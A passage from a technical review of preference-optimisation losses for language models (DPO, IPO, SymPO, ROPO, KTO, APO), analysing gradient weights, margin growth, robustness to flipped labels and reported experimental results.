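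An optimiser changes parameters, however, and the gradient of π⁻ with respect to them is π⁻ · ∇θ log π⁻. The factor π⁻ cancels the 1/π⁻, so both log-probabilities enter the update with the same weight w, which goes to zero. Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because the derivatives with respect to the two rewards are equal in size. DPO's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are also equal in size, so the contrast comes from differentiating with respect to probabilities for DPO but rewards for reward models.

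A milder asymmetry remains. Suppose the policy chooses from a short list of responses and has one adjustable score (a logit) for each. A small update raises the preferred response's score by h and lowers the rejected one's by h. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, log π⁺ has risen by h(1 − π⁺ + π⁻) and log π⁻ has fallen by h(1 + π⁺ − π⁻). With π⁺ = 0.6 and π⁻ = 0.1, the fall is three times the rise, but the preferred response still gains probability. It can lose probability only if updates interfere with one another, for instance because the responses share parameters.

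Yan and colleagues trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. The effect was mildest when the network initially gave both the preferred and rejected responses a fairly high probability, as a model would if it had written them itself.

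Their results on full-size models match only in part. On maths problems, GPT-4 gave its top mark to 32.2% of Baichuan2-13B's answers before DPO. This share rose to 37.1% after training on pairs the model had written itself and fell to 26.8% after training on pairs from other sources. For the 33-billion-parameter version, it was 44.5% before DPO, 47.5% after training on the model's own pairs and 46.6% after training on outside pairs, so the outside pairs did no harm. The two kinds of pairs also differed in content, so starting probability may not explain the gap in the smaller model.

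### How the margin grows over time

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, turn the gradient weight into an equation for the margin over time. They reduce the policy to two possible responses with one score each, and they let the training steps become infinitely small. Each update raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. If the unit of time absorbs the learning rate, the margin grows at a rate equal to its weight:

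dΔ/dt = βσ(−βΔ) = β/(1 + e^(βΔ)).

To solve this, set u = e^(βΔ). Then du/dt = β²u/(1 + u), and separating the variables gives

(1 + 1/u) du = β² dt, so u + log u = β²t + C.

A pair that starts at the reference has u = 1 at t = 0, so C = 1. In terms of the scaled margin,

e^z + z − 1 = β²t.

The pair reaches z = 1 at time 2.7, z = 2 at 8.4, z = 4.6 at 103 and z = 10 at about 22,000, with time measured in units of 1/β². For large t, the margin is approximately (1/β) log(β²t). The margin grows without limit, but each doubling of the training time adds only 0.69/β, or about 7 at β = 0.1.

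Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response alone follows the same curve in this two-response setting. Its loss is −log π⁺, which equals −log σ(Δθ), a logistic loss with β = 1 and no reference model. Its weight falls to 1% of the maximum at a policy margin of 4.6, whereas DPO's weight at β = 0.1 falls to that level at a relative margin of 46. DPO therefore keeps lowering the rejected response's probability for much longer. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, DPO's gradient norm was 10 to 20 times that of supervised fine-tuning.

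IPO's squared loss, (Δ − 1/(2τ))², gives a linear equation:

dΔ/dt = 2[1/(2τ) − Δ], so Δ(t) = (1/(2τ))(1 − e^(−2t))

for a pair that starts at Δ = 0. The margin covers half the distance to its target by t = 0.35 and 99% by t = 2.3, and then it stays there. Xu and colleagues give the rate as 2τ² instead of 2, because their proof uses the loss (τΔ − ½)², which is τ² times this one. The end point is the same.

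### How well the equations fit real training

Xu and colleagues tested the equations mainly on Qwen3-8B, which they trained with LoRA adapters and AdamW on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then repeated the test on six other models. All runs used β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.1 for IPO, which sets IPO's target at 5.

| Model | Final margin, DPO | Final margin, IPO |
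|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1540 | about 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |

The paper gives inconsistent lengths for these runs, ranging from 1,000 to 3,000 steps, but the gap between the two losses is far too large for that to matter. The gap also persists when the random seed changes. In four repeats of 1,000 steps, DPO's margin ended at 152, 348, 785 and 2,219, while IPO's stayed between 4.9 and 7.1.

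The evidence that IPO's margin converges to exactly 1/(2τ) is mixed. In a sweep over τ, the margin ended at 45.9 for a target of 50, 26.2 for 25, 8.0 for 10, 3.3 for 5 and 4.9 for 2.5. The average error is 33%, most of it from the last run. With a target of 5, Mistral's margin ended at 0.5, and Qwen3-8B's ended at 0.4 after training on the full MATH set. These margins are bounded, but they are so far below the target that a run that had hardly trained would look the same.

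The evidence that the margin grows logarithmically under DPO is weaker. The predicted curve, with fitted constants, explained 85% of the variance in the main Qwen3-8B run. Xu and colleagues also ran DPO with 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt and measured the margin six times in each run. A logarithm fitted better than a straight line in two of these three runs, a result they call inconclusive.

Their run with two responses per prompt contradicts the equation. The average margin started at zero, reached 11.1 at step 50, and grew to 156.1 by step 300, a 14-fold increase between those steps. Since the weight only falls as the margin grows, the equation allows at most a sixfold increase. The main runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first 50 steps. If this run did the same, the limit would still be only 11-fold.

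The margins are also too large for a pair's own gradient to have produced. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1540 means z = 154, where the weight is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. AdamW probably accounts for part of the growth, because its rescaling can keep the steps large while the gradients shrink. Other pairs probably account for the rest, because a pair that still has a large weight can widen the margins of pairs the policy has already learned.

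Xu and colleagues account for these effects with an "effective β" fitted to the data, which is β/4.4 for the 500 problems. Even with this smaller value, a margin of 1540 corresponds to z = 35, where the weight is below 10⁻¹⁵ of its maximum. Their experiments support the claim that DPO's margin keeps growing and IPO's doesn't, but not the predicted speed.

### The argument for IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, regard this unlimited growth as a flaw and designed IPO to prevent it. RLHF replaces preferences between pairs with a reward for each single response. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps that replacement. Their more general objective, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) restates, works on the preferences directly:

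E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ πref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution of rival responses, p is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log(p/(1 − p)) equals the reward of y minus the reward of y′. Setting Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) therefore gives the RLHF objective, from which DPO is derived. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p and the symbol τ for the KL coefficient.

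To compare IPO with DPO, suppose there are only two responses, y⁺ beats y⁻ with probability p, and the rival is equally likely to be either response. Counting a tie with itself as half a win, y⁺ wins ¼ + p/2 of its comparisons and y⁻ wins ¾ − p/2, a difference of p − ½. The best policy under IPO's objective reweights the reference by exp(win rate/τ), so its margin relative to the reference is (p − ½)/τ. At p = 1 this is 1/(2τ), the target in IPO's loss. DPO's best margin is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

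| Probability that raters prefer y⁺ | Best margin, DPO (β = 0.1) | Best margin, IPO (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 0.999 | 69 | 4.99 |
| 1 | no limit | 5 |

When raters always prefer y⁺, the reward difference is infinite, and no value of β makes the KL penalty large enough to balance it. The best policy gives the rejected response zero probability whether β is 0.01 or 10. β still affects how quickly training approaches that policy.

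Preferences are often uncertain, but a dataset may not record that. If each pair has only one label, the observed frequency is 1 even where raters would split 60 to 40, and −log σ(βΔ) has no minimum at any finite margin. This may affect RLHF less, since a separate reward model has to fit many pairs at once and usually assigns them finite differences in reward.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Gheshlaghi Azar's team demonstrated the problem on a synthetic bandit task, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options. DPO was prone to overfitting on this task, and IPO could avoid it.

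*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that IPO limits how far the ratio between the two responses' probabilities can move from the reference, but not how far each probability can move. If both log-probabilities fall by 40, a margin that was on target stays on target. IPO therefore doesn't rule out the drop in preferred responses' probability that Yan and colleagues describe.

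### Does the unlimited margin matter in a finite run?

The argument for IPO assumes that training continues forever, but real runs stop. By the margin equation, a pair takes about 96 times as long to reach z = 9.2 as to reach z = 4.6. In Kruzhilov's stopping model, this slowing makes the final margin finite for every β. In the HelpSteer3 runs, a larger β did keep the policy closer to the reference once β was above the peak.

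The runs of Xu and colleagues went differently. Their β was 0.1, a common value, and the margins still went into the hundreds or beyond. Several conditions could explain the contrast:

- Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, so a small weight meant a small step, while Xu and colleagues used AdamW.
- Kruzhilov trained on human judgements and measured held-out pairs. Xu and colleagues trained on solutions with a verified right and wrong answer, where the preference really is certain.
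- The main Qwen3-8B run passed over its 500 problems about 16 times, if it lasted 2,000 steps. Roughly one pass over 11,600 MATH problems produced a smaller margin, 465, but that is still z = 46.

Neither paper varies these conditions one at a time. The reply is convincing for short runs with plain gradient descent, but the concern behind IPO looks justified, at least for the margin, when training makes repeated passes over clean labels with AdamW.

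However, a very wide margin does not necessarily make a model worse. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy. On IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, they found that DPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than IPO on each of three models. IPO ran at its default τ, so tuning might close that gap, but these scores show no sign that DPO's unlimited margins harmed the models.

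### Hinge, exponential and probit losses

Tang and colleagues place DPO and IPO in one family with SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which uses a hinge loss. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, give SLiC's loss for one pair as

max(0, δ − Δθ) − λ log πθ(y_ref | x),

where δ is the target margin. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a response y_ref from the fine-tuning data, with strength λ. It helps to hold the policy in place, since this version has no reference model.

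Under the hinge loss, the margin rises at a constant rate and stops abruptly at δ. If updates from other pairs push the margin back below δ, the pair immediately regains its full weight.

Because this loss uses the policy margin, some pairs can be saturated before training begins. The two pairs from the previous section had reference margins of 30 and −30. If δ = 1, the first pair gets no gradient from the hinge, even in the first step. The second gets the full weight until its margin has risen by 31.

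Losses that flatten only on the right differ most on badly ranked pairs. The table below gives results from the same margin equation for four of these losses. The hinge's corner is at z = 1, and times are in units of 1/β².

| Loss | Weight at z = −10, relative to z = 0 | Time from z = −10 to 0 | Time from z = 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 10 | never (stops at 1) |
| Logistic (DPO) | 2 | 11 | 152 |
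| Probit | 12.7 | 2.9 | about 140,000 |
| Exponential | 22,000 | 1.0 | 147 |

When z is positive, the exponential loss behaves almost exactly like DPO's. Its margin follows z = log(1 + β²t), so it also grows logarithmically and without limit. The probit loss's weight falls much faster, roughly as e^(−z²/2), so its margin still grows without limit, but only in proportion to the square root of log t.

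The exponential loss gives one pair at z = −10 as much weight as 22,000 pairs at the reference. If that pair is hard but correctly labeled, training focuses on it quickly, but if its label is wrong, that one mistake can dominate the batch. The probit loss and IPO have milder forms of the same problem. IPO gives a pair ten target margins below zero 11 times its starting weight.

DPO caps the weight of a pair with a reversed label at twice its starting value, which limits the damage any one such pair can do. But the weight stays near that cap as long as the policy disagrees with the label.

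## What happens when a loss flattens on both sides?

One way to limit the damage from reversed labels is to flatten the loss on the left as well, so that the pairs the policy ranks worst also have little weight in the gradient. The sigmoid loss σ(−z) does this.

A decreasing loss that flattens on both sides cannot be convex. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so the gradient weight −βℓ′(z) never shrinks as z falls. For the loss to flatten on the left, that weight would have to shrink toward zero there.

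### Why reversed labels cancel

Suppose that labelling errors reverse a share ε of the labels at random. A pair with scaled margin z under its correct label has margin −z under the reversed one, so its expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

If the loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C, then ℓ(−z) is C − ℓ(z), and the expression becomes

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εC.

The term εC is the same for every policy, and 1 − 2ε is positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. So if one policy has a lower average loss than another on clean labels, it also has a lower expected loss on noisy ones, even when ε is unknown.

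The gradients lead to the same result. A reversed label pulls along −∇θΔθ with the weight at −z. A symmetric loss has the same weight at z and −z, so the net weight is (1 − 2ε)w(z). For DPO the two pulls don't match, and the net weight is

β[(1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z)] = β[σ(−z) − ε].

This reaches zero at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and is negative above that. The table shows how the mismatch grows as the policy learns the true preference. A correctly labelled pair has scaled margin m, a reversed pair has margin −m, and weights are in units of β.

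| m | DPO, correct label | DPO, reversed label | Sigmoid, either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |

At a margin of m = 3, the total gradient from reversed labels under DPO equals that from correct labels in size when only 4.7% of the labels are reversed. Under the sigmoid loss, half the labels must be reversed, whatever the margin.

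Even so, noise at ε = 0.4 leaves only a fifth of the clean signal, so training needs many more pairs to distinguish that signal from chance.

### A hard pair looks like a wrong label

A pair can reach z = −5 because its label is wrong or because the policy has learned a rule, such as "longer answers win", that fails on this pair. The sigmoid loss depends only on z, so it gives the pair 2.7% of its peak weight in either case, the same as a pair at z = 5.

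Any bounded symmetric loss has this problem. The area under the weight curve equals β times the total drop in the loss from far left to far right. Because the loss is bounded, that drop is finite, so the weight has to fade in the tails, and symmetry makes it fade equally in both.

By the margin equation from the previous section, a preference pair trained alone takes 6 units of time to go from z = −5 to 0 under DPO and 158 under the sigmoid loss, where one unit is 1/β².

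Three symmetric losses appear in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, which presents the method SymPO (symmetric preference optimisation):

| Loss | Formula | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | 1 | βσ(z)σ(−z) |
| Ramp | ½ − z/2, clipped to between 0 and 1 | 1 | β/2 for z between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | β everywhere |

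The ramp is the harshest of the three because a pair below z = −1 gets no gradient, so only updates from other pairs can raise its z above −1. At β = 0.1, this cut-off is a relative margin of −10. The paper's sample code clips ½ − z instead of ½ − z/2, which moves the cut-off to a relative margin of −5.

The unhinged loss is a straight line, so it is unbounded and no pair loses weight. Reversed labels cancel under it just as exactly, so robustness to random flips doesn't by itself require flat tails.

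### What SymPO's guarantee covers

SymPO applies a symmetric loss to DPO's scaled margin. Its theoretical goal is only that the trained policy should earn a higher average true reward than the reference policy.

The proof goes through rankings. Call a learned reward rank-preserving if it puts any two responses in the same order as the true reward does whenever their true rewards differ. In DPO-style training the learned reward is β log(π/πref), so a rank-preserving policy raises better responses by a larger factor than worse ones. Write R for the true reward and W for the ratio π/πref. Then

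E under π [R] − E under πref [R] = Cov(R, W),

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the reference. W rises whenever R rises, so the covariance is positive and the policy has improved.

The remaining step is to show that minimising the loss gives a rank-preserving reward. This holds for any classification-calibrated loss, which means a loss whose minimiser picks the more probable label. The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses all qualify. The argument rests on three assumptions:

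- Raters favour a response more than half the time exactly when its true reward is higher.
- Every possible pair of responses has a positive probability of appearing in the data.
- At least two responses differ in true reward, and the reference gives every response some probability.

The second assumption is far from true of language models, whose datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, as the paper acknowledges.

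The guarantee doesn't distinguish SymPO from DPO, either. The logistic loss is also classification-calibrated, and random label flips with probability below one half don't change the majority preference, so DPO's ideal minimiser on noisy data is rank-preserving too. Symmetric losses have an advantage only when policies fall short of the ideal minimiser, because they preserve the order of any two candidate policies, including the imperfect ones that real training produces.

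The paper extends this to asymmetric noise, in which the flip rate depends on whether the better response was listed first or second. It argues that swapping the order at random turns such noise into uniform noise. Swapping evens out the average flip rate, but each pair can keep its own rate. Suppose the better response comes first in half the pairs (group A), where no labels flip, and second in the other half (group B), where 40% flip. The noise multiplies the loss on A by 1 and the loss on B by 0.2. On clean labels, a model with sigmoid losses of 0.30 on A and 0.10 on B beats one with losses of 0.10 on A and 0.35 on B (an average of 0.20 against 0.225). On noisy labels, the first model loses, with a weighted sum of 0.32 against 0.17. The claim holds if the order of the responses was random to begin with.

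One of the paper's motivating examples also violates the theory's requirement that flip rates be below one half. A rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's reverses every label on which GPT-4 did worse, and no choice of loss can recover those labels.

### What a symmetric loss can't recover

If raters prefer y⁺ with probability p, the expected sigmoid loss is

pσ(−z) + (1 − p)σ(z) = p − (2p − 1)σ(z).

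For any p above one half, the expected loss keeps falling as z grows. The ideal margin is therefore infinite, whether raters split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Under DPO, the ideal value of z is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.04 for the first split and 4.6 for the second. A symmetric loss therefore preserves the order of the responses but not the size of the reward difference between them.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also prove in *ROPO* that the best policy under the sigmoid loss assigns each preference a probability of 0 or 1, no matter how evenly the raters were split. They cite this as a reason to keep some of DPO's loss, because less extreme probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities.

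### SymPO on flipped labels

The first SymPO experiment trained a small image network as a reward model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits for 100 epochs. In each pair, the larger digit had the higher reward. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the model ranked correctly, averaged over five seeds.

| Loss | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
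| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses did much better under noise. The symmetric condition can't fully explain this, because the unhinged loss also satisfies it and only matched the logistic loss at ε = 0.2. The flat left tail probably explains much of the improvement, because a network can memorise reversed labels in 100 passes over the data if their gradients stay at full strength.

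The second experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with β = 0.1 throughout. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The percentages are win rates, and the last column gives results for ROPO's loss without the rest of that method.

| Dataset and flip rate | DPO | Sigmoid | Ramp | ROPO's loss |
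|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, 0 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Anthropic-HH, 0.2 | 81.8 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| Anthropic-HH, 0.4 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 81.2 |
| UltraFeedback, 0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 0.2 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 0.4 | 55.5 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 58.4 |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every row, but more than half of its lead at ε = 0.4 was already there with no flipped labels (3.0 of 5.2 points on UltraFeedback, 1.3 of 2.5 on Anthropic-HH). This may be because the original datasets contain many wrong labels, or because the sigmoid loss suits this β and learning rate better. The ten random seeds behind each average varied the generated responses. The paper doesn't describe repeated training runs, so the significance tests may not account for differences between runs.

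### ROPO keeps part of the weight on the left

ROPO mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses:

4α/(1 + α)² · [−log σ(z) + ασ(−z)].

Only the sigmoid term has an even weight. The whole loss has the weight

β · 4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−z)[1 + ασ(z)],

where the factor in front scales the peak to β. Far to the left the weight levels off at 4α/(1 + α)² of that peak, which is about a quarter for α = 14, the value in the main experiments. At z = −4 a pair keeps 31% of the peak weight, and at z = 4 it keeps 7%. The sigmoid loss by itself gives 7% at both points. ROPO's loss is therefore still one-sided in the strict sense, but a badly ranked pair counts for much less than under DPO without dropping out.

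Liang and colleagues combine this loss with two other steps. They alternate training with a filtering step that discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. They then sample new responses to the prompts from the discarded pairs and add back the new pair with the smallest loss, always treating the new response as the rejected one.

The filter works better with their loss than with DPO's. When they trained Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts with some labels flipped, about 60% of the pairs with the largest ROPO losses had wrong labels, compared with 34% for DPO. They describe this as the loss distinguishing noisy pairs from clean ones. For a fixed policy, however, both losses fall as z rises, so both would discard the same pairs. The gain must come from the policies that the two losses produce. A policy trained with DPO fits more of the wrong labels, so those pairs no longer have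 large losses.

An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback separates the components. The numbers are win rates against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

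The first two rows look like the trade-off in the derivation, with a small drop on the original labels and a gain that grows with the flip rate. The small drop is doubtful because the 90.6 comes from a published DPO model, Zephyr-7B-β, while the other numbers come from new training runs. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component, but at 40% flips, changing the loss function accounts for 3.7 of the 5.0 points gained, and filtering adds 1.7.

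ROPO's most striking results are on the Reddit summaries. With Mistral-7B, ROPO fell from 79.0% to 75.8% when 40% of the preference labels were flipped, while DPO fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. The ROPO runs used all three of its components, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

### KTO scores one response at a time

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a two-sided loss, but bases it on prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses. It trains on single responses that a rater has marked desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed the theory. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them.

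Let s = log πθ(y | x) − log πref(y | x) be the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability, and let K be the reference point. The value of a response is

λ_D σ(β(s − K)) if it is desirable, and λ_U σ(β(K − s)) if it is undesirable.

The loss is λ minus this value, where λ is λ_D or λ_U, the constants that weight the two kinds of response. Kahneman and Tversky's value function uses powers, which made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function. Since 1 − σ(u) = σ(−u), the loss on each response is a sigmoid.

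The gradient with respect to s has size

λβσ(β(s − K))σ(β(K − s)).

The gradient's magnitude peaks at λβ/4, where s = K, and shrinks toward zero on both sides. If λ_D = λ_U, mislabeling a desirable response as undesirable turns λσ(−u) into λσ(u), so random labeling errors cancel as they do for pairs. Some later summaries of KTO write the loss with −log σ instead, which removes both the plateau for badly ranked responses and this cancellation.

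#### The moving reference point

K is meant to be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates K within each small batch. It matches each prompt with a response that belongs to another prompt, averages s over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through K, so K changes the size of each response's gradient but not its direction.

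A response that the policy hasn't changed has s = 0. It starts at the peak, but as training moves the policy and K rises, it slides away:

| K | Share of peak weight at β = 0.1 | Share of peak weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 79% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 2.7% | practically zero |

The slide affects desirable and undesirable responses in opposite ways. An unchanged desirable response is now on the left of the curve, like a badly ranked pair. If training raises its probability, its weight grows until s reaches K. An unchanged undesirable response is on the right, as though training had already lowered its probability. Lowering its probability further reduces its weight. With a large K, such a response could get almost no gradient throughout training.

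How far K rises in practice depends on how it is estimated. In Kruzhilov's DPO runs, the policy's KL divergence reached about 1 per token, or 200 for a 200-token response. KTO's mismatched responses would probably give a much smaller value, because little in training would raise the probability of an answer to a different question. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that K quickly approaches zero if supervised fine-tuning has already used the same desirable responses, and that K can then be fixed at zero.

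#### The case for ignoring extreme examples, and against it

Their Proposition 4.1 formalises the effect of the flat tails. A response's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as s − K goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this flattening, because human feedback is noisy and a desirable response with a very negative s may be mislabeled. They also warn that KTO may underfit by ignoring responses that are hard to learn but necessary for recovering the true reward. They recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for data with more of either.

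For underfitting, they suggest a lower β and more epochs. At s − K = −50, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the weight from 2.7% to 94% of its peak. The peak also falls tenfold, but an optimiser such as AdamW can compensate.

They also prove that when labels contradict each other and a majority p prefers response a to response b, DPO's best policy can still give b the higher probability, while a KTO update always shifts probability towards a. At p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, DPO's best policy favours b only if the reference model favours b by more than 58 to 1. The comparison is uneven because it sets DPO's best policy against the direction of a KTO update. DPO's expected update from the reference model also shifts probability towards a.

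#### An ablation of the left-hand plateau

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback for one epoch and changed one part of the loss at a time. GSM8K contains school maths problems, BBH contains hard reasoning tasks, and TyDi QA tests question answering in many languages.

| Loss | GSM8K | BBH | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
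| KTO with K fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |

The third row is the most direct test of the second flat side. Replacing the sigmoid with −log σ lowered the score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, but raised it by 5.4 on TyDi QA. The change brought all four scores within 2.5 points of DPO's. In this setting, the shape of the loss seems to explain most of the difference between KTO and DPO, while the switch from pairs to single responses seems to explain very little.

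These scores are sensitive to other settings. Lowering λ_D from 1 to 0.5 reduced the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, a larger drop than changing the shape caused. The ablation also used the same learning rate for every loss, although according to the paper, KTO's best learning rate is 2 to 10 times DPO's.

### APO-zero gives each response its own curve

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, return to pairs but keep a separate sigmoid for each response. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the changes in log-probability of the preferred and the rejected response. Their APO-zero loss is

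−σ(βs⁺) + σ(βs⁻).

The anchor is fixed at zero, so a response that the policy hasn't changed is always at the peak. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the loss, so the loss is symmetric with C = 0. Random flips therefore again only rescale it by 1 − 2ε.

In the worked pair from the first section, DPO's shared weight nearly vanished after the rejected response had fallen by 52 units and the preferred one by 2. APO-zero has a separate curve for each response, so at β = 0.1 the rejected response has 2.2% of its peak weight left, but the preferred one still has 99% and training can continue to raise it. If a preferred response has itself fallen by 50 units, it has only 2.7% of its peak weight left, and training can barely raise it.

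A second version, APO-down, has the loss σ(βs⁺) − σ(βΔ). It is meant for cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones in the data, so it lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers the rejected one more. This version is not symmetric, so label flips don't simply rescale it.

The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 epochs on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the average change over all 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. "Paired KTO" applies KTO's loss to both responses in a pair.

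| Source of the pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, minimally revised by GPT-4-turbo | −1.68 | 0.79 | 2.93 | −5.22 |
| Two of the model's own answers | 0.56 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 1.60 |
| Two answers from other models | −0.74 | −2.89 | −1.99 | 0.64 |
| The model's answer and a fresh one by GPT-4-turbo | −6.94 | −5.21 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

Training with APO-zero on the revised answers improved the starting model by 7.65 points at the best checkpoint. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose that checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark, so the average improvement of 2.93 points is more reliable. On a later edition of the benchmark, APO-zero beat DPO only when trained on the revised answers.

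Paired KTO, APO-zero and APO-down all have gradients that shrink in both directions, yet their scores on a single dataset differ by up to ten points. The main cause seems to be whether the loss raises or lowers the probability of the preferred response. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the flat tails help.

### Does the loss need to be convex?

In classification, a convex loss is easy to minimise when the model is linear in its parameters. Language models are not linear in their parameters, so their training problem is non-convex whatever the loss. Convexity in z still guarantees that badly ranked pairs keep their weight, and two-sided losses lack this guarantee.

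In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) approach the question from the theory of human choice. DPO combines a model of how people choose with a proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. They prove that any strictly increasing function ψ, combined with any strictly increasing choice function with values between 0 and 1, corresponds to some strictly proper loss. Training then minimises ψ(−Δ). Since ψ needn't be convex, the sigmoid loss qualifies.

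This seems to contradict the SymPO paper, which classes all symmetric losses as unable to recover probabilities. A short calculation resolves it. Let q be the model's probability that the first response wins, and let η be the true one. For the sigmoid loss with a logistic choice function, the matching proper loss charges q when the first response loses and q − log q when it wins. The expected charge is

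q − η log q,

which is lowest at q = η, as it should be. But preference training never uses the second charge. It lists the winner first in every pair, so a win for the first response costs 1 − q and a win for the second costs q. The expected loss is then

η(1 − q) + (1 − η)q,

a straight line in q with its minimum at 0 or 1. The proper loss exists, but training on pairs doesn't minimise it. DPO's log loss avoids the problem because its two charges mirror each other, so listing the winner first changes nothing.

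The theorem of Zhou and colleagues shows that non-convex losses fit into the same framework as DPO, but not that they learn correct probabilities. Their toy experiment adds little, since it compares a new family of losses with the exponential loss rather than with DPO's loss. The new losses won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons at three settings.

Strict monotonicity excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises again beyond its target. Zhou and colleagues warn that such losses can cause problems in optimisation. It also excludes the hinge and ramp losses, which are exactly flat in places. Yet the ramp loss beat DPO in all the SymPO comparisons above, though by only 0.1 points in one of them, so strict monotonicity is a poor guide to which losses work in practice.

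## Why can training on a pair fade while the policy still ranks it wrongly?

DPO's gradient weight, βσ(−βΔ), depends on how far the policy's margin has moved from the reference model's, not on whether the policy now favours the preferred response. This matters most for pessimistic pairs, on which the reference model favours the rejected response, because the weight can shrink before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

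If a pair has Δref = −40 at β = 0.1, and training has raised the policy margin Δθ to −10, then Δ = 30 and z = 3. The pair's gradient weight is now 0.047β, less than a tenth of its initial 0.5β, but the policy still makes the rejected response e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the preferred one.

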